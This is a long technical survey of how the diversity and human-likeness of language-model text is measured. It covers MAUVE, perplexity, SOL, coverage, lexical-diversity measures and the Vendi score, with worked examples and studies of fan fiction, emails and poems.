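A MAUVE score is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used to calculate it. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, calculated the score repeatedly for one model and found that it changed with the numbers of texts and clusters. With the usual rule of one cluster for every ten texts in a collection, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts.

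Part of the problem is that the rule keeps clusters small. A cluster that should contain ten texts from each collection can easily contain seven from one and thirteen from the other by chance. Because the rule adds clusters as texts are added, this noise never averages out. Jiang and colleagues' comparisons of real text with real text scored 0.960 with 512 texts and 0.962 with 1,024, which suggests a practical ceiling of about 0.96 under this rule. GPT-2's score of 0.94 was therefore probably closer to the human level than it appears. If the number of clusters stays fixed instead, the score tends to rise as the samples grow.

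Model rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves. Pillutla and colleagues got almost the same ranking with anywhere from 100 to 5,000 clusters. But small genres get too few clusters to show much of the variety within them. The 29 romances in the Brown design, for example, would get about three.

Text length can dominate a MAUVE score. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, split human-written messages into a shorter and a longer half and obtained a score of only 0.060 between the two. In the same study, replies from an instruction-tuned model scored 0.254 against human counsellors' replies, while replies from a model further trained on substitute counselling data scored 0.907. The second model may well have learned the counsellors' style, but some of the improvement could come from learning how long a reply should be.

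MAUVE is also insensitive to changes early in a text, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and its state at the last token depends most on recent words. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) lists this as a fault of MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings, and Kornhardt and colleagues reproduced it by replacing tokens near the beginning of each text. A tuned model that opened every continuation with the same cheerful preface might therefore see little drop in its score. Some other embedding models cut off long texts, so a score based on them misses changes later in the text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists common ones that accept between 75 and 256 tokens by default. At 256 tokens, the score would depend on roughly the first 190 words of a 1,500-word continuation.

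The same study found that weaker embedding models gave higher MAUVE scores for the same generated texts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) found that the choice of embedding model mattered more than the choice of distance. MAUVE, MMD and two other distances ranked text generators almost identically when they used the same embeddings, but changing the embeddings moved one generator from second place to ninth.

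### Why perplexity and token entropy miss mode collapse

Another common single score is generative perplexity. A separate model, usually GPT-2 Large, assigns a probability to each token in the generated texts. The perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability, so predictable text gets a low score, which is supposed to be good. Much of the recent research on generative perplexity concerns diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing one token at a time. Researchers usually can't calculate exactly how likely such a model is to produce a given human text, so they score its output instead.

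Repetitive text is also easy to predict, so researchers began to report token entropy as well, as *Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains. Token entropy measures how evenly the tokens in a text are distributed over the vocabulary, and it is averaged over all the texts. A text that repeats one phrase has low token entropy. Together, the two scores reveal loops within a text, but neither compares one text with another.

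An identity shows what goes wrong. Let Q now be the generator's distribution over whole texts and J the distribution of the model that scores them. Perplexity depends on the cross-entropy, the average of −log J(x) over generated texts x, and

cross-entropy of Q and J = entropy of Q + KL(Q‖J)

The entropy here measures variety across texts, unlike token entropy, which measures variety within each text. A generator can lower the total by becoming more like J or by producing fewer distinct texts.

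Suppose J assigns a probability of 0.5 to a news report and 0.25 each to a sermon and a love story. The table uses base-2 logarithms.

| Generator | Entropy | Divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities as J | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always writes the news report | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always writes the sermon | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The generator that always writes the news report gets a better perplexity than one that matches J perfectly, but always writing the sermon gives a worse one. Losing variety therefore improves perplexity when the remaining texts are easy to predict, as they probably are in most cases of mode collapse.

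Kornhardt and colleagues took 3,000 real web texts of 1,024 tokens each and gradually replaced them with copies of a single one. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while token entropy stayed at about 5.437. By the end, every text was the same, so both scores were those of the copied text, and the size of the improvement depended on which text they had chosen. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 64 texts used eight times each had a perplexity of 25.7, barely different from the 26.0 for 512 different texts.

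Adding a second score of the same kind can't fix the problem. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that, for any two scores that grade texts separately and average the grades, a generator that produces at most two different texts can achieve the best possible trade-off. Franca and Tong built a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text, and a higher token entropy than real text, but its MAUVE score was only 0.004.

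Human or automated ratings of individual texts have the same weakness.

### SOL

Kornhardt and colleagues designed SOL (sliced optimal transport for language) to avoid both the clusters and the dependence on a single token. SOL represents each text by the network's internal states at all of the text's tokens. Each state is a point in a high-dimensional space, so a text is a cloud of points and a corpus is a collection of clouds.

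Comparing clouds directly would take a lot of computation, so SOL reduces each one to a single number. The program picks a random direction, records how far along it each token lies, and sorts these values. It then multiplies the sorted values by a random smooth curve and averages the results. Some curves give more weight to tokens at the extremes and others to tokens in the middle, so the number can reflect the cloud's shape as well as its centre.

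Each collection is now a list with one number per text. The program sorts both lists, pairs their numbers in order, and averages the squared differences. The square root of this average is the Wasserstein distance between the lists, which measures how far the numbers in one would have to move to match the other. SOL repeats the process with many random directions and curves, usually 1,024 of each, averages the squared distances and takes the square root. A final constant adjusts for the number of dimensions.

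Suppose three human texts have the values 1, 4 and 7 for one direction and curve. If the generated values are 2, 4 and 6, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, and the distance is √(2/3), or about 0.82. If all three generated values are 4, the squared differences are 9, 0 and 9, and the distance is √6, or about 2.45. The second collection has the same average as the human texts but no variety, and this lack of variety increases SOL.

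In the experiment with copied texts, SOL rose sharply as perplexity improved. Kornhardt and colleagues also tried a milder test with news articles. They started with a mixture of world news and sport that matched the reference and gradually removed the sport, and SOL rose. It also rose when they added business and science articles instead. A distance should rise in both cases, but a researcher who saw only the increase could not tell whether the collection had lost a topic or gained one.

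Kornhardt and colleagues compared SOL with MAUVE on the same eight combinations of GPT-2 version and sampling method, using fresh texts and the original human ratings. With GPT-2 Large as the embedding model, the lowest correlation with ratings of how human-like the texts were, after allowing for variation between runs, was 0.881 for SOL and 0.857 for MAUVE. With only eight items to rank, swapping two adjacent ones can produce a difference that large. The gap was wider with Dream, a newer model that processes text in both directions, at 0.952 for SOL and 0.881 for MAUVE, though the two measures tied on how interesting the texts were.

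SOL's results also depend on the embedding model. Two samples of real text were 0.22 apart with GPT-2 Large and 2.49 apart with Dream, so SOL values are comparable only when the embedding model is the same. Models that process text from left to right cause the opposite problem to MAUVE's by making SOL too sensitive to the beginning of a text, since an early change affects every later state. With one such model, OLMo-2, shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised the distance from 0.87 to 2.05, while doing the same in the last 5% raised it only to 0.91. With Dream, the two shuffles had about the same effect, so Kornhardt and colleagues recommend it.

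They also recommend 5,000 texts per collection. AI Brown has at most 500 for each model and setting, so small differences between models would probably be unreliable. In theory, SOL is zero only if two collections are identical, but the proof assumes that the embedding model never gives two different texts the same final state. The proof also covers only the exact distance, while the practical version uses a limited number of directions and curves.

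### Different failures with the same score

A model that has lost a register completely can get the same MAUVE score as one that has lost none. In the example with ten equally common registers, the model that never writes the tenth scores about 0.92, ignoring chance. A model that writes all ten, but gives five of them 15.5% of its texts each and the other five 4.5% each, also scores about 0.92. A modest shift of style in every register could produce these uneven shares by pushing texts across the boundaries between neighbouring clusters. MAUVE is also the same if P and Q are swapped, so a model that writes every human register and adds one that nobody uses can get the same score as a model that leaves one out.

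SOL has the same limitation. In the example with human values of 1, 4 and 7, the collection with no variety was 2.45 away. Adding 2.45 to each human value gives a collection that is just as far away but has lost no variety.

Squared MMD is especially insensitive to errors in small registers. Jiang and colleagues point out that if a generator matches human text except in a small share of its output, the squared MMD is proportional to the square of that share. If 5% of the texts are wrong, the squared distance is 0.25% of what it would be if all of them were. If legal notices are rare, a model could therefore replace every one with a news report and still be very close to the human collection.

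Like the average shift, MAUVE and SOL do not depend on which continuation belongs to which seed, so a model that swapped two equally common registers could still get a perfect score.

Franca and Tong recommend reporting several distances based on different kinds of embedding, along with separate measures of variety. This makes it less likely that a flaw in one embedding model decides the result, but it does not show which texts are missing. Jiang and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups before the test, reporting how often each one appears, and comparing human and generated texts within each subgroup that has enough of them. If the model never produces a subgroup, they record it as missing instead of leaving it out of the analysis. The genre labels in BE21 and Koditex are ready-made subgroups, although some genres have too few texts for a separate score.

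## Finding which human texts a model reaches and misses

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) used real news articles to show that MAUVE can fail to distinguish a missing kind of text from an added one. The reference collection contained world news and sport. It was compared with a collection of world news alone, which lacked one of those topics, and with an equal mix of world news, sport, business and science, which added two. The two comparisons produced almost identical MAUVE scores.

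Separating these faults takes two numbers, the share of generated texts that resemble human writing and the share of human writing that the generated texts cover. Researchers had already run into the same problem with generated images. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) compared several versions of a face generator. One version produced varied faces, but nearly all of them were distorted. The standard single score rated it about as good as a version whose faces were much better but less varied.

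### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of generated items that fall within the region occupied by real items, and recall is the share of real items that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. To estimate these regions, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues turn every item into an embedding and draw a ball around it that just reaches its kth nearest neighbour in the same collection. The balls together make up the region. They are small where items are close together and large where items are sparse. A larger k widens the region and raises both precision and recall. They chose k = 3, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.

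Le Bronnec and colleagues applied the method to large language models in 2024. They gave base and tuned models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, ten words from a web page and collected 4,000 continuations from each model. The tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their base versions, and larger models had higher recall. In a separate test, where the models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, the tuned models' recall rose with more example biographies in the prompt, then levelled off. These models are now old, but the results were early evidence that tuning improves the typical text while narrowing the range.

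### Density and coverage

A single broken text can make recall misleadingly high. Suppose three human news reports score 10, 11 and 12 on a scale from impersonal to chatty, and three human love stories score 20, 21 and 22. A model writes three texts that score 10.4, 10.9 and 11.6, and a looping text that scores 30. With k = 1, the looping text's ball extends to its nearest neighbour among the model's texts, 18.4 points away, so it covers every love story. Recall is 6 out of 6, even though the model wrote no love stories.

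Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* by drawing balls only around the real items. They define coverage as the share of real items whose ball contains at least one generated item. The love stories' balls each have a radius of 1 and contain no generated items, so coverage is 3 out of 6.

Precision has a similar weakness. An odd human text gets a huge ball, and every generated text inside it counts as realistic. Naeem and colleagues replace precision with density, which reduces the effect of a single oversized ball. Density is the number of human texts whose balls contain a given generated text, divided by k and averaged over all generated texts.

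| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Generated texts in at least one human ball | 3 of 4 |
| Recall | Human texts in at least one generated ball | 6 of 6 |
| Density | Average number of human balls around a generated text, divided by k | 1.5 |
| Coverage | Human texts with a generated text in their ball | 3 of 6 |

Density can exceed 1, which makes it awkward to interpret. In this example, a quarter of the output is broken, but density is still 1.5 because each of the other texts lies in two human balls. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) caps each generated text's contribution at 1, which lowers the result here to 0.75.

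Coverage also has a known ideal value. Suppose the human and generated texts come from the same distribution and there are equally many of each. Take one human text and rank all the others by their distance from it. Each of the k nearest is about equally likely to be human or generated, and the text goes uncovered only if all k are human. With large samples, the expected coverage is therefore

1 − 1/2ᵏ

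or about 0.969 for k = 5. When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from one artificial distribution, coverage was 0.97 but recall was only 0.67, which looks as if a third of the variety were missing. They also took a generator with ten kinds of output and gradually shifted its output towards a single kind, much as mode collapse does. Coverage fell steadily, while recall barely reacted until that kind made up about 90% of the output.

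Coverage also has faults. It counts a human text as covered whether one generated text lies nearby or fifty do. If a corpus contains 40 very similar legal notices, a model could cover most of them with one good notice and write news reports in place of the other 39. Salvy and colleagues give a human text full credit only when k generated texts lie in its ball, and partial credit for fewer. They then rescale the score so that 0.7 means the output is equivalent to 70% good samples and 30% bad ones. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) describes another failure, in which coverage stayed at 1 while the researchers made the generated points steadily more varied.

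Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, ran simple tests on six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures, and every measure failed many of them. Coverage did well when the generator dropped some kinds of output but, like all the others, failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions matched. This matters for register, which may affect only a small part of what an embedding represents. Räisä et al. conclude that none of the measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, and that sample size affects all of them. A human-against-human baseline with the same sample size helps with both problems.

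### Comparing a model with an equal sample of people

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, built their method around such a baseline. It has six steps:

1. Divide the human texts at random into a reference sample and a held-out sample of the same size.
2. Compute an embedding for every human and generated text.
3. Find the directions in which the reference texts vary most, keep enough of them to account for 90% of the variance, and describe all the texts by these directions alone.
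4. Measure the distance from each reference text to its 15th nearest reference neighbour, and use the median distance as the radius for every ball.
5. Calculate coverage, the share of reference texts with a generated text within the radius, and the in-boundary rate, the share of generated texts within the radius of a reference text.
6. Put the held-out human texts in place of the generated ones and calculate both numbers again.

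They repeated this with 50 random divisions and averaged the results. Fitting the directions to human texts alone keeps model texts from affecting the space, but it also means that a feature found only in model texts can disappear in step 3 if human texts hardly vary in that direction.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the two numbers with uses for a rope. Four people answer "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model answers "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer reaches both human answers about lassoing, and its second reaches the swing. No model answer reaches the belt, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers are near a human one, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3. A rope can be used as a lash, so an answer outside the boundary isn't necessarily bad.

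The full experiment had three tasks: uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. Five tuned open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did each task at temperatures 0.3 and 1. Each sample contained 2,000 texts, or 500 for the word lists.

| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
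| Rope uses | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Word lists | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.899 |

The model figures are averages over the ten combinations of model and temperature. The best combination for fan fiction, Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 1, had a coverage of only 0.553. Coverage was higher at temperature 1 than at 0.3 on every task, and larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones from the same family.

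About 10% of the held-out human stories fell outside the boundary, because some people write stories unlike any in the reference sample. Only 3.4% of the models' stories did. If a model matched the human distribution, its stories would fall outside about as often as human ones, so the models' higher in-boundary rate is a sign that they produced too little unusual writing.

When Yang and colleagues pooled 2,000 stories in equal parts from all ten combinations, coverage was 0.544, slightly below that of the best combination alone. Pooling all 20,000 stories from the five models raised it to about 0.69, still lower than the coverage of 2,000 stories by people. This suggests that the models mostly miss the same human texts.

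A model's texts can also differ widely from one another without covering human writing. Across the ten combinations, the rank correlation between the variety within a model's fan fiction and its coverage relative to people was only 0.345. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that generated fiction varied more within a genre than human fiction did. But in prize-nominated fiction, generated works were less similar to human works (0.541 on average) than human works were to each other (0.635).

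### Central and peripheral texts

Yang and colleagues ranked the reference texts from central to peripheral. A text counts as peripheral if it is far from its nearest neighbours and from the average of the whole sample. The table gives coverage for the best model and temperature on each task.

| Task | All texts, model | All texts, people | Outer 30%, model | Outer 30%, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
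| Rope uses | 0.622 | 0.889 | 0.274 | 0.674 |
| Word lists | 0.666 | 0.894 | 0.153 | 0.647 |
| Fan fiction | 0.553 | 0.885 | 0.256 | 0.620 |

People also reached fewer of the peripheral texts, since these have few neighbours by definition, but the models fell much further behind people on these texts. In fan fiction, the model reached 62% as many texts as people did overall and 41% as many in the outer 30%.

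The model's extra shortfall on unusual stories depended on sample size. It disappeared with samples of 200 stories each instead of 2,000. At that size, the model reached 54% as many fan fiction texts as people did overall and 61% as many in the outer 30%. As the samples grew, people's coverage of unusual stories rose faster than the model's, so a study with only a few dozen texts per register could easily miss the extra shortfall.

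Coverage is a yes-or-no result for each human text, so a researcher can read the texts that a model missed. Yang and colleagues did this for one division of the fan fiction, in which the best model covered 1,085 texts and missed 915.

| Feature | Covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Names a character from the books | 89% | 60% |
| Names a place from the books | 37% | 18% |
| Introduces a character from outside the books | 10% | 19% |
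| Average number of quoted passages | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Sentence fragments | 26% | 34% |
| Romance between a man and a woman | 32% | 26% |
| Any romance | 73% | 72% |

The covered stories were more conventional, with familiar characters, plenty of dialogue and complete sentences. But the missed stories had a somewhat more repetitive vocabulary, with an average type-token ratio of 0.57 compared with 0.61 for the covered ones.

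Some of these differences probably come from the prompt, which specified only a Harry Potter fan fiction story of a certain length, so naming Harry or Hogwarts was the obvious way to comply. The human authors were writing for Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site whose readers already knew which books a story was about. Yang and colleagues also point out that the models wrote complete short stories while the human texts are excerpts, which could account for some of the fragments. They say their results are conditional on this prompt and sample.

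The prompt also limits what the experiment can show about registers. Each model answered the same request thousands of times, while every human author chose what to write about, so the experiment measures variety among answers to one prompt. Coverage might well be higher if the models were given long seeds from different stories, which would supply much of the missing variety in subject and style. All five models are small by current standards. They are also all tuned, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from tuning.

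### How much depends on the radius and the embedding

That the models cover less than people do is much more certain than how much less. In fan fiction, the models' average coverage was 53% of the human figure with the radius set at the median of the neighbour distances. It was 36% with a stricter radius, at the 25th percentile, and 82% with a looser one, at the 90th. Two other embedding models gave 59% and 58%. The models stayed below people on average in every case, but whether they reach "half" of human fan fiction depends partly on the radius.

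Yang and colleagues also tried giving each text its own radius, as Naeem and colleagues do. People's coverage of the fan fiction then rose to almost exactly 1, as the formula for identical distributions predicts (1 − 1/2¹⁵ is about 0.99997). The best model's coverage was 0.593, so the gap remained. But when the human baseline is so close to the maximum, coverage can no longer be used to distinguish a good human sample from a slightly narrower one.

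The human baseline may also be a little too high. The researchers didn't know who had written each story, so similar stories by one author could end up in both the reference and held-out samples.

Two graduate students and two language models judged 600 pairs of texts to test whether texts that are close in the embedding also seem similar to readers. They didn't know which texts came from a model or which pairs counted as matches. For answers about uses for a rope, they rated 77% of the covered human answers as clearly similar to the nearest model answer, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones. The fan fiction results were weaker.

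| Clearly similar in | Covered text and nearest model text | Uncovered text and nearest model text | Human text and nearest held-out human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | 52% | 32% | 62% |
| Event | 32% | 11% | 42% |
| Style | 43% | 24% | 70% |

Covered texts did better on everything the judges rated, even when each student's ratings were taken alone. But more than half of the covered stories in the audit were not clearly similar in style to the model story that covered them. This is a serious problem for a study of registers, where style and situation matter more than subject. Coverage measured with this embedding probably overstates how much of the human range of style a model reaches.

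### When a thin line covers almost everything

A set of generated texts can come close to most human texts and still lack most of their variety. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with points scattered over a flat area. A single curve passes through the neighbourhoods of enough points to reach a coverage of 0.89, although positions on the curve vary in only one dimension. A model's texts would show the same pattern if they ranged from formal to chatty but every other feature changed in step, so that all of the chatty texts and none of the formal ones were narrative.

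Xiao and colleagues detect this with local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the points around a given point spread in. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach, while on a plane it quadruples it. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours in order, the estimate is

dimensionality = −1 / average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ), for i from 1 to k − 1

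With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as on a line, this gives about 1.3. With neighbours at the square roots of those distances, as is typical of a plane, it gives about 2.5. Both values are too high because they are based on only four neighbours, but the value for the plane is correctly twice the value for the line.

Xiao and colleagues tested eight tuned models. Each model played 1,144 invented people, described by 26 attributes such as age, job and hobbies. For each person, it answered a 44-question personality test, judged moral dilemmas and wrote self-introductions. Only the personality test had human answers for comparison. These came from 2,058 people in the United States and had a dimensionality of 14.4. Coverage or dimensionality alone would have made one of the models look good on this test. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, 0.80, but a dimensionality of only 7.3. MiniMax-M2-Her,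 a role-play model, had a dimensionality of 22.3 but a coverage of 0.06, so its answers were very varied but almost entirely unlike those of real people.

### Coverage register by register

Nobody seems to have applied coverage to long seeded continuations one register at a time. Le Bronnec and colleagues suggest calculating precision and recall separately for groups of people, such as genders or ethnic minorities, but not for registers. Milička and colleagues compare seeded continuations by genre, but with dimension scores. Li and colleagues come closest. They had OLMo continue stories from three sources and compared each source separately using MMD and variance. Differences in style between the three sources were more than 90% smaller in the fully tuned model's continuations than in the human endings. Coverage would probably be lowest for *The New Yorker*, whose style was furthest from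 the other two, and reading the missed stories would show what kinds of fiction had disappeared.

AI Brown already contains suitable texts, but the seeds need to be chosen carefully. If a researcher tested whether a model's continuations of 40 sermons cover the real endings of the same 40 sermons, the model would have been given the opening of every text it had to reach, an advantage that a held-out sample of other sermons would lack. A fairer test divides the sermons in half and uses the real endings of one half as the reference. The openings of the other half serve as seeds for the model, and their real endings serve as the held-out human sample. The human and model endings then follow the same openings and are compared with the same reference texts.

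The researcher should also record the genre of the continuation that covers each human text. A sermon might count as covered only because a continuation of an essay was close to it, which would mean the model can write such a text but doesn't when continuing a sermon.

Biber's features or style embeddings would suit this purpose better than an embedding that mainly reflects subject matter. Each register should have its own radius, because legal notices resemble one another much more than short stories do. With a radius suited to fiction, one generated notice would cover nearly all the human ones.

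The main obstacle is the small number of texts. Splitting the 29 romances in the Brown design in half leaves about 14 in the reference sample, so none of them would have a 15th neighbour. With k = 3 and 14 texts on each side, Naeem and colleagues' exact formula gives an expected coverage of 0.90 for a perfect model, and each missed text would lower the result by seven percentage points. Combining the 126 fiction and humour texts would make the figures steadier, but it could hide a model's failure to write convincing romances if its mysteries were good. In fan fiction, even 200 texts on each side were too few to show the extra shortfall at the edge, so a proper test would probably need several hundred human texts from each register.

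## Counting variety and repetition

Many studies use simpler measures than coverage, such as the number of different words in a text or the similarity between a model's outputs, and call the result diversity. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, mostly because some describe single texts and others compare texts with one another.

### Different words within a text

"A rose is a rose", an example in slides from Covington Innovations, has five words but only three different ones, so its type-token ratio is 0.6. If the sentence appears twice in a row, the ratio drops to 0.3. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because a 2,000-word text doesn't have twice the vocabulary of a 1,000-word one.

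*MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007) describes a program that avoids this problem by calculating a moving average. With a 100-word window, for example, it takes the ratio for words 1 to 100, then for words 2 to 101, and so on to the end, and averages the results. With a four-word window, "A rose is a rose" scores 0.75, and the doubled sentence scores 0.71. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is therefore suitable for comparing texts of different lengths, but it is barely affected by repetition at distances greater than the window. If a model repeated a 150-word paragraph ten times, the output would score about the same as a single copy with a 100-word window.

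MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average number of words it takes for the ratio of distinct words to total words to fall below a fixed level, usually 0.72. A program counts from the first word until it does, then starts again from the next word. It repeats this backwards through the text and averages the two results. In "A rose is a rose" the ratio is 0.75 after four words and 0.6 after five, in either direction, so MTLD is 5. Real texts score much higher, and programs usually skip very short ones.

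Milička and colleagues calculated MATTR with a 100-word window for AI Brown and AI Koditex, their collections of seeded continuations. Every model's vocabulary was at least as varied at temperature 1 as at temperature 0, except DeepSeek's in Czech, and several Anthropic models were close to the human level at both settings. Temperature had no systematic effect on the models' register scores, however, so a sampling setting can evidently change the variety of words without changing the range of registers.

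*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can have a varied vocabulary and still repeat themselves. The study collected up to ten answers from each of 18 recent models to each of 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or writing a cover letter. The tasks covered emails, essays, workplace chat and social media posts. Every model scored higher on MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety, than a human corpus from before ChatGPT in all four kinds of writing, a total of 72 comparisons.

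Some of the gap may come from text length, since it was widest where the human texts were shortest, as with tweets. Emails give the fairest comparison because the lengths were similar. The human emails, from the energy company Enron, scored 101.5, while the models' emails scored from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5). But the old office emails had different purposes from the benchmark tasks, so the result doesn't show that the models used more varied words than people would have for the same tasks.

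### Repeated openings and phrases

Roongta and colleagues also compared the first five words of a model's answers to the same task. They calculated the share of answers with the most common opening and rescaled it so that ten different openings score 0 and ten identical ones score 100. If seven out of ten emails start with the same five words, the score is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.9 × 100, or about 67.

The models scored between 24.8 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 91.2 (Mistral Large). Converted back, these scores mean that the most common opening accounted for about a third of DeepSeek's answers to a typical task and more than nine in ten of Mistral's. Mistral's MTLD was still about average for the group. MTLD is calculated for each email separately, so a model that wrote the same email ten times would get the same average as one that wrote it once.

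Many of the repeated openings in emails were greetings to the person named in the task, and people would use these too. Removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by 1.2 to 8.7 points, but Mistral's was still 90.0. There is no human score for comparison, because nobody collected several people's answers to these tasks.

Phrases can also recur across different tasks. Researchers usually count n-grams, which are sequences of n words, and report each one's frequency per million words. In AI Brown, "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words, but it never occurs in BE21, the human corpus that supplied the seeds. The shorter "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in AI Brown and 7 times in BE21. Milička and colleagues found the longer phrase mainly in tuned models, from several companies, and rarely or never in base models.

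BE21 has about a million words, so a phrase this common should have appeared there well over a hundred times, and chance can't explain its absence. The rate amounts to about 4,400 occurrences in the 27 million tokens of AI Brown, or roughly one for every four texts. But Milička and colleagues chose the phrase because ChatGPT users already knew it, so its frequency isn't a measure of how formulaic the models' writing is overall.

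For Czech, they listed the most frequent four-word sequences instead. The most common one in the human corpus, meaning "regardless", occurs about 15 times per million words. In AI Koditex, the most common one, meaning "and that is the", occurs 346 times per million. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which sometimes got stuck in loops, produced about four-fifths of these. Another sequence on the list is the word for "against" repeated four times, and its 1,017 occurrences come from a breakdown in a single text. Counting how many texts contain a phrase, as well as how often it occurs, would reveal such cases.

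Lists of supposedly typical AI phrases also go out of date. In the SlopBench tasks, the typical model used "delve" no more often than people did. But the models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per thousand words, while none of the human corpora had more than 0.041. Some of that gap may exist because people didn't bother to type em dashes in emails and chat messages.

Other methods don't require a list of phrases. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) presents a program that calculates several such measures, including the compression ratio, which measures how much a collection shrinks when software such as gzip compresses it. Repetitive text shrinks more. The program can also replace each word with its part of speech before compressing, so that "the old woman down the street" and "a tall man at the door" count as the same pattern. Roongta and colleagues tried a compression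 ratio in a pilot but dropped it because it didn't separate the models clearly.

### A million poems

The largest count of this kind covers only poetry. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 tuned open-weight models write 1.1 million English poems. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had models write the requests, so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording.

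"Light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems. Other frequent words and phrases were specific to certain models. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and the Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Eleven models together gave 1,219 poems the title "The Weight of Light".

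Matthews and Hamilton used Jaccard similarity to compare a model's poems on the same topic and in the same form. Jaccard similarity is the number of content words two poems share divided by the number of distinct content words in the two combined. For example, two models began haiku about prison with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". These lines share three of five distinct words, a similarity of 0.6. The complete haiku share three of 19, or about 0.16, because the remaining lines differ.

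The average for haiku, the most repetitive form, also happens to be 0.16. Couplets had the lowest average, 0.08. The example shows that an average that looks low can include poems with nearly identical first lines. Matthews and Hamilton don't give a comparable average for human poems, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from the poems' shared topic.

They used human poems to measure how heavily the models reused their most common words. They ranked the content words in a model's poems by how many poems contained each one, then calculated what share of these appearances came from the top 1% of words. They did the same for pairs of rhyming words.

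| Share of appearances due to the top 1% | Models | Human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | 46.3–61.5% | 24.9% |
| Rhyming pairs | 30.7–49.8% | 11.9% |

The models had many words available. Even the model with the fewest rhymes used 3,794 different words in rhymes no more than two lines apart. But the models used most of their words rarely, which is why Matthews and Hamilton call them lazy.

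The human figures come from only 1,442 poems, compared with about 70,000 per model, and this probably exaggerates the difference. A larger collection contains more rare words, so the top 1% of its vocabulary includes more words. If a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of ordinary text, the top 1% of a 10,000-word vocabulary accounts for 53% of all occurrences and the top 1% of a 100,000-word vocabulary for 62%. The human poems also had a different mix of forms and topics, and they were published, so they are probably more inventive than most. A fairer test would draw 1,442 poems from each model with the same mix of forms as the human collection.

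### From average similarity to the Vendi score

Average similarity works with any way of comparing two texts, including embeddings, and researchers often report its complement, average dissimilarity. Its main weakness is that it changes little once a collection is fairly varied. Suppose a collection is divided equally among registers, and texts are identical within a register but have nothing in common across registers. Average dissimilarity is then 0.94 for 16 registers and 0.88 for eight, so losing half the registers barely changes it.

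Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would fall from 16 to 8 in this case. It estimates how many completely different texts would be as varied as the collection. The analyst puts the similarities between all n texts in a table, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₙ, are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the collection divides into independent groups. The score is

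Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The first lines of the two haiku have a similarity of 0.6, so the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is 1.65. The score for the complete haiku is 1.97, nearly the same as for two poems with no words in common.

The Vendi score doesn't require human texts, so it is easy to use but can disagree with coverage. In the invented example below, people write in ten registers equally often. Texts in the same register are again identical, and texts in different registers share nothing.

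| Model | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all ten registers equally often | 0.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Writes only five of them, equally often | 0.80 | 5 | 50% |
| Writes all ten, but 82% of its texts are news | 0.32 | 2.4 | 100% |
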